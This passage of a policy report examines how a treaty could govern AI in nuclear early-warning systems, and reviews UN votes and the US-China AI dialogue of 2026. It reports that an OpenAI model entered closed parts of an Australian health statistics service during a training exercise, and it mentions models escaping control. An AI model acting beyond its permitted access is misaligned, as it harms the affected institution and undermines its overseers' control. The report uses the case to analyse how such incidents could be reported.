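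A neutral body could host the system and, like the test-ban organisation, report events without judging them. Neither rival could then deny the other access to the building. But a neutral host would need round-the-clock staff and warning data that governments share with very few allies. The Moscow centre required 12 duty officers from each country to keep two on every shift. An AI centre would also need engineers available at all hours to explain strange results.

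### Who is liable for a wrong or missing alert

Disputes over liability for much smaller risks held up the Moscow centre, so negotiators should settle liability before anyone starts building. No payment could make up for a nuclear war, but compensation could matter for lesser harm, such as the crash of a fighter that took off during a false alarm.

If governments were liable for wrong reports, they might send fewer reports or make them vaguer. Missing reports are also hard to penalise. The memorandum required launch details only "whenever available", so a government could have blamed almost any gap on its sensors.

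Under a more workable clause, governments would waive claims over honest mistakes, but knowingly supplying false data or hiding a known fault would be a breach. The clause would also need to protect contractors, who might otherwise refuse to supply the software. Each government would remain responsible for what it did after an alert. Otherwise, a leader who acted on a false alarm could blame the joint system.

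### Who may update the model

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change certain limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and any member could veto it.

Thirty days may be reasonable for a limit on computing power, but a faulty warning model could do harm within an hour. In early warning, emergency powers should therefore let a party switch off the joint model or restore the previous version, but not install a new one. Switching the model off would be safe only if both countries could still rely on their own systems.

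Requiring both parties to approve every update would protect them from hidden changes, but it would also let either party block the repair of a flaw. Suppose Russia tests a new missile and engineers find that the joint model does not recognise it. Russia could veto the correction. The treaty could therefore require the display to mark that missile type as "not covered" until the parties agree on a correction, so that officers would know a "no launch" reading did not rule out a launch of that missile.

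The treaty could also let an update take effect unless a party objects by a deadline. A party could then not delay an update by failing to respond, but it could still block one by objecting. If each state ran its own model, no rival could block a correction, and the treaty would only need to require states to report changes that affected shared procedures.

### War and interrupted data

The memorandum of 2000 had no rule for war or for a party that stopped sending data. Some treaties do address war. Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a member of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends, even if it has given notice of withdrawal.

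Few governments would accept that rule for live warning data, because they might have to tell an enemy when they fired conventional missiles. Launch notices have continued under more hostile conditions, including the war in Ukraine. A treaty could therefore let the parties stop sharing live data during a war but require them to keep their hotline open and continue giving notice of long-range launches.

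Data may also stop without either party choosing to cut it. Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025, according to Su and colleagues. If Russia had been sending data from those radars to Washington, American officers might have mistaken the gap for a sign that Russia was preparing to attack, and Russia might have suspected American involvement in the strikes.

The system should distinguish between "no launch detected", "no data" and "data withheld". A regular signal could confirm that the connection was working. Its format should look nothing like a warning, to avoid repeating NORAD's 1980 error.

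An interruption alone should not count as a hostile act, since power cuts and maintenance also interrupt the test-ban network.

### Which states must join

Two nuclear-armed rivals could agree on a treaty more easily than all nine nuclear states, but their treaty would cover fewer dangers. A US-Russian agreement might help the two countries interpret each other's launches, but it could not require China to explain its own. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of arms control will work for three nuclear "peers". Greene would begin with talks among the United States, Russia and China, then bring in Britain and France. That would still leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

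The treaty should not require a long list of states to ratify it before it takes effect, because that requirement has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force. Two or three governments could start and let others join later. States that did not help write the rules might resent them, as Chinese officials did with the Hague Code of Conduct, so the founders should allow for renegotiation.

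Allies would also expect a say. The United States runs NORAD with Canada, so it could hardly share all of NORAD's warnings with a rival unless Canada agreed. Countries under American nuclear protection would want to know whether the treaty could delay a response to an attack on them.

### How a party leaves

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies such a right. All parties can also agree to end it. Most arms control treaties spell out the terms:

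| Agreement | Notice | Conditions for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No reason required, but only after a minimum term |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events, explained to the UN Security Council |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Extraordinary events that threaten a party's supreme interests |
| US-Russian warning centre (2000) | 6 months | No reason required |
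| New START (2010) | 3 months | Extraordinary events that threaten a party's supreme interests |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events, and no exit during an armed conflict |

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from a treaty limiting AI training, based on how quickly the fastest major AI data centre was built. Members would then have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. By similar reasoning, a state leaving an early-warning treaty should give the others enough notice to replace the data they would lose. That could take years if they needed new satellites, and a government that wants to leave is unlikely to keep sending useful data for that long, so it is safer for each party to keep a complete warning system of its own.

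Even under a treaty with no exit clause, nobody could force an unwilling government to send honest data. Many states do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their objections have not brought the country back. A party can also stop cooperating without leaving, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START. A treaty could require a party that suspends participation to announce which data it is withholding and to attend a meeting within days.

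### Why governments wait, and whether an agreement would last

In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, last revised in May 2026), Canfil asks why arms control mostly concerns technologies that at least one side already has. A state with an early lead keeps its work secret so that rivals cannot copy it. Its rivals also keep their work secret, so the leader cannot tell how close they are. It may overestimate its lead and see no reason to accept limits. By the time it learns their actual progress, the technology is usually emerging or already in use.

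Canfil makes this argument with a mathematical model of how states learn about each other. The evidence includes data on agreements since 1850 and two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. Canfil concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short.

Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at around seven months, which may be short enough to make early limits attractive on Canfil's account. But that figure is for AI models in general, and neither government knows how good the other's secret warning software is. Greene adds that states fear barring themselves from a technology that an enemy may adopt.

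Perry World House accepts that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new, but thinks people overstate the obstacles to an agreement. Its main argument is that militaries adopt new technology slowly, because officers have to change their training, doctrine and routines before it gives them much advantage. AI's commercial origins may also help, because negotiators can refer to published testing standards instead of secret military ones.

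Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Even if armed forces adopt a new model slowly, they may face its effects at once, for example if hackers use it against a warning network.

The history of early warning partly supports Perry World House's point about slow adoption, since the first American satellite programme lasted more than half a century. But engineers can install new software without replacing satellites. Even if slow adoption made an agreement more durable, governments would first have to want one, so Canfil's problem would remain unsolved.

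### One full treaty or a short framework

A full treaty would put every rule in one binding text, so governments would know exactly what they had accepted. But they might need their legislatures' approval again whenever a technical rule changed. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Perry World House warns that polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could prevent states from negotiating treaties or carrying them out.

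Governments could instead sign a short framework and put the details in technical annexes. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer took a similar approach, committing its members to research before they agreed on binding limits. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast to leave limits until after the research. Finke's proposal for AI training would apply limits from the start and give members five years to agree on when to relax them.

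An early warning framework could begin with a few binding duties. People would make every decision to launch, no warning program would be connected to launch equipment, and no party would knowingly send false data. Annexes could contain definitions, message formats, tests and update procedures. A joint commission could amend the annexes by agreement, as the US-Russian commission could have done under the memorandum of 2000.

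But the drafters of that memorandum also postponed liability and taxes, and disputes over both delayed construction. The treaty text should settle questions that determine whether a state can join, such as whether a joint report of "no launch" would limit its right to retaliate, and leave details that will change with the technology to annexes.

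## What governments have said, voted for and agreed

None of the main official statements and agreements on AI and nuclear weapons since 2022 would put AI into a shared warning system. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. These promises have no legal force. No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, which called for human control over nuclear command systems.

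### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Negotiators of an AI treaty would have few working agreements to build on. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House, Russia's war in Ukraine obstructed an extension, and so did American worries that the US arsenal was too small to cope with China's build-up. In May the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years ended without an agreed document, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

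Nuclear-armed states are strengthening their forces. In March, President Emmanuel Macron disclosed a plan to enlarge the French arsenal, and the United States is expanding its missile defences through the Golden Dome programme. Russian officials once made the joint warning centre in Moscow depend on what the United States did about a much smaller missile defence plan, so Golden Dome could make Russia even less willing to share warning data.

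In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI.

The declaration also gives no date for the dialogue. China still rejects three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister said officials would continue to coordinate, but President Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Talks on risk may suit China better than talks on reductions, because it could join without accepting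 a limit on its weapons. The three governments could discuss launch notifications or AI in warning systems in talks on risk.

### Two promises of human control

In a 2022 paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted in December 2025, includes both wordings in its preamble but credits the 2022 wording to Britain and France alone. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still stands by the 2022 wording.

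Under the US-Chinese promise, a state could let software detect missiles, judge whether they were an attack and write the president's briefing, as long as the president gave the order. The 2022 promise covers more of these steps, because a warning informs the decision, but it leaves "critical" as vague as that year's US policy review did.

Neither promise sets a minimum time for the decision or requires that leaders be able to question the software, so neither protects against automation bias.

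The promises are also ambiguous about software that prevents a launch. A fail-safe that rejected a president's order would take part of the decision away from a person, so a strict reading of "human control" would rule it out. On a looser reading, the promises only forbid letting machines start a nuclear attack, so an automatic block would be acceptable. A treaty on fail-safe measures would need to settle this.

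Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Their promises therefore depend heavily on who is in office, and Biden left the presidency two months after making his.

### What the General Assembly demanded

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a vote, first addressed AI in nuclear command systems in 2025. Its disarmament committee approved a draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The resolution is not legally binding. In it, the Assembly:

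1. demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons
2. urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI will stay under human control and will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves
3. called for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums
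4. put the subject on the agenda of its next annual session, which began in September 2026

The resolution raises concerns that AI could distort the information leaders receive, shorten the time they have to respond, and produce "hallucinations", or false outputs that look credible, but it does not ask states to remove AI from nuclear command. Its demand covers the whole command system, not only the launch decision, so it probably applies to early warning too. States may keep details of their safeguards secret, since the resolution asks them only to inform other governments voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

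The resolution does not define human control or oversight. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), researchers at a Singapore institute, write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that states still have to define these terms. They also ask how anyone could hold governments accountable for such secret systems.

The table shows the votes of the nine nuclear-armed states alongside the two joint promises. It also includes a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted on the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* and from Mennesson and Harjani.

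| State | AI in nuclear command (80/23) | Military AI in general | Joint promises on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | 2022 and 2024 |
| Russia | Against | Against | Neither |
| Britain | Against | Did not oppose or abstain | 2022 |
| France | Against | Did not oppose or abstain | 2022 |
| China | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain | 2024 |
| India | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain | Neither |
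| Pakistan | Abstained | Did not oppose or abstain | Neither |
| Israel | Against | Against | Neither |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Neither |

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against resolution 80/23. It is unclear whether states voted on a follow-up in the autumn of 2026.

### Why the nuclear-armed states refused

Mennesson and Harjani report that Britain, France and the United States said they could not support resolution 80/23 because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia called the discussion premature because the nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed the subject among themselves. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose.

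The Western complaint is accurate but narrow. The preamble lists no benefits of AI for command systems, though it acknowledges that AI could help verify disarmament and calls for nuclear applications of AI to contribute to reducing risk. If the three governments meant what they said, they want to keep the option of using AI in command systems and would resist a treaty that banned it from early warning. They might accept one that allowed AI under human control.

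They may have had other reasons besides the complaint. Britain and France voted against a demand that closely resembles their own policy, which the drafters had quoted. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. A government that publishes its policy on human control gives other states a standard to judge it by and may have to explain any later change.

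Neither Britain nor France opposed or abstained on the resolution on military AI in general, which set up informal exchanges in Geneva. Their resistance therefore seems specific to nuclear systems.

The United States has a broader objection. It supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the one in 2025. Its delegation said the text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, according to Klare. New wording about the benefits of AI in nuclear command would not remove that objection.

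These votes are imperfect evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty. A government can vote against a text that other states wrote and later accept much the same commitment in one it negotiated. It can also vote for a resolution because the vote doesn't bind it to anything. But the binding treaty the Rome Declaration called for would need the consent of governments that did not support even a non-binding text.

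### How the United States and China agreed on an AI channel

The current AI talks between the United States and China follow a May 2026 summit in Beijing, where Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said officials held a first dialogue in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an AI incident channel at those talks. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

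The White House announced the agreement after Xi's state visit later that month. It consisted of a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. It was unclear from the announcement what type of incident the channel would cover or what the alerts would contain, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

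The two governments also use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. China's foreign ministry, however, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The choice between "AI" and "super intelligence" could affect which systems the talks cover. A small program that recognises missile plumes is plainly AI, but it is not "super intelligence", which normally means a system far more capable than people. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two governments may mean the same thing. In a binding text, though, the difference could give either government a reason not to report a fault in its warning software.

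### What the two sides wanted from November

The September talks left most of the details for later. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred a reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The new channel would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

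Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account that had spoken to people involved in the talks, gave a more detailed agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person connected with the Chinese negotiating team told the account that time had been short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The account proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

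Rules of this kind, like those for US-Russian launch notifications, would make the channel much more useful. But a penalty for silence would go further than most confidence-building measures, and China's official summary included none of these points.

As of 17 November there was no public information about who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but it is unclear whether officials also held the separate session.

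### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on limits for military AI. AsiaOne quoted him in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He then said the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

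The first version would cover every military decision, including the classification of a missile, while the others would cover only major actions, which include a nuclear strike but may not include a warning report. "Involved" is also weaker than the 2024 wording, "human control", because a person who only receives a program's recommendation is involved in some sense.

The Chinese account contains no such agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. It also reports that Trump called for cooperation in areas including farm products, energy and super intelligence. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) likewise notes that China's foreign ministry described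 no specific safety mechanism.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Goals for November | Exchange testing methods, keep human judgment in command, set up incident alerts | Official summary gives no specific goals; a state-media account wants definitions, reporting rules and consequences |
| Military AI | The presidents agreed that people must be involved in major actions | Xi said AI must remain under human control |

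Bessent's claim is plausible, because Xi made the same general point in 2024 and again in Shenzhen. But until both governments publish the same wording, neither can easily hold the other to it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would the channel cover a nuclear false alarm?

Neither government has publicly said whether the channel covers nuclear warning. An AI agent breaking into a rival's warning network would be a natural reason to send an alert, especially if the governments adopted the American idea of reporting threats to national security.

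A false alarm from a state's own warning software fits the descriptions less well. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's super intelligence models, and Yuyuan Tantian of models that escape or go out of control. A program that mistakes sunlight for a missile has made an error in normal operation, not escaped or gone out of control. The state could stay silent about it without breaking any publicly known rule.

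Even an incident outside the military shows how much the two governments would have to define. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that patient records had been accessed. The victim was Australian and the known harm was small, so the United States might see no reason to tell China. But China might want to know that an American model had entered a government system without permission, because the next system entered could be Chinese.

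According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Such exchanges would be a reasonable way to agree on examples of reportable incidents, though distrust could slow even that.

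Economic officials have led much of the work so far, and they do not run missile warning centres. If they also staffed the channel, the armed forces would have to pass an alert about a nuclear system to another department before it reached the rival. That might be fast enough for a cyber incident that unfolds over several hours, but it would be too slow for a warning of missile attack.

### Russia's preferred forums

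Russia supports a UN role in governing civilian AI. In November 2026 the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the subject, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, says in Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) that the resolution's supporters want a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations. He accuses Western countries of trying to block it.

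The draft leaves out military uses of AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, citing the UN, reports 47. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

Russia has been much less willing to let the wider UN membership shape rules for weapons. It opposed both 2025 resolutions on military AI. In November 2026, Russian opposition also weakened the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Participants agreed to keep working on rules until 2028 but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

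Russia said it opposed resolution 80/23 because nuclear-armed states should talk first. That may be a sincere preference for a smaller forum or a way to delay. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen offers a test, because Russia could raise AI in nuclear command there without involving states without nuclear weapons. If it refused, a preference for a smaller forum would no longer explain its position.

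### Outside rules and bilateral talks

The nuclear-armed states, most clearly the United States, object more to who makes the rules than to human control. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The next day, Bessent praised the agreement with China on human involvement. After the September deal, Stan reports, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

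China's foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance and that China was also ready to continue its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). But China's support for the UN is limited on weapons, as it abstained on resolution 80/23 and on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons.

The measures these governments have accepted so far require little of them. They can promise human control, hold a dialogue or open a channel without revealing how their warning systems work, and nobody can check whether they keep the promise. Their willingness to talk is therefore weak evidence that they would accept inspections or a shared model, which would give a rival some influence over their nuclear systems.

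A modest agreement would avoid most of their stated objections. The nuclear-armed states could negotiate it among themselves, allow each to use AI in its own warning system, and promise that people will make every launch decision. The United States and China could also extend their new channel to cover incidents involving nuclear warning networks. For now, the AI talks have no public mandate on nuclear warning, and the Shenzhen declaration on nuclear risks does not mention AI.
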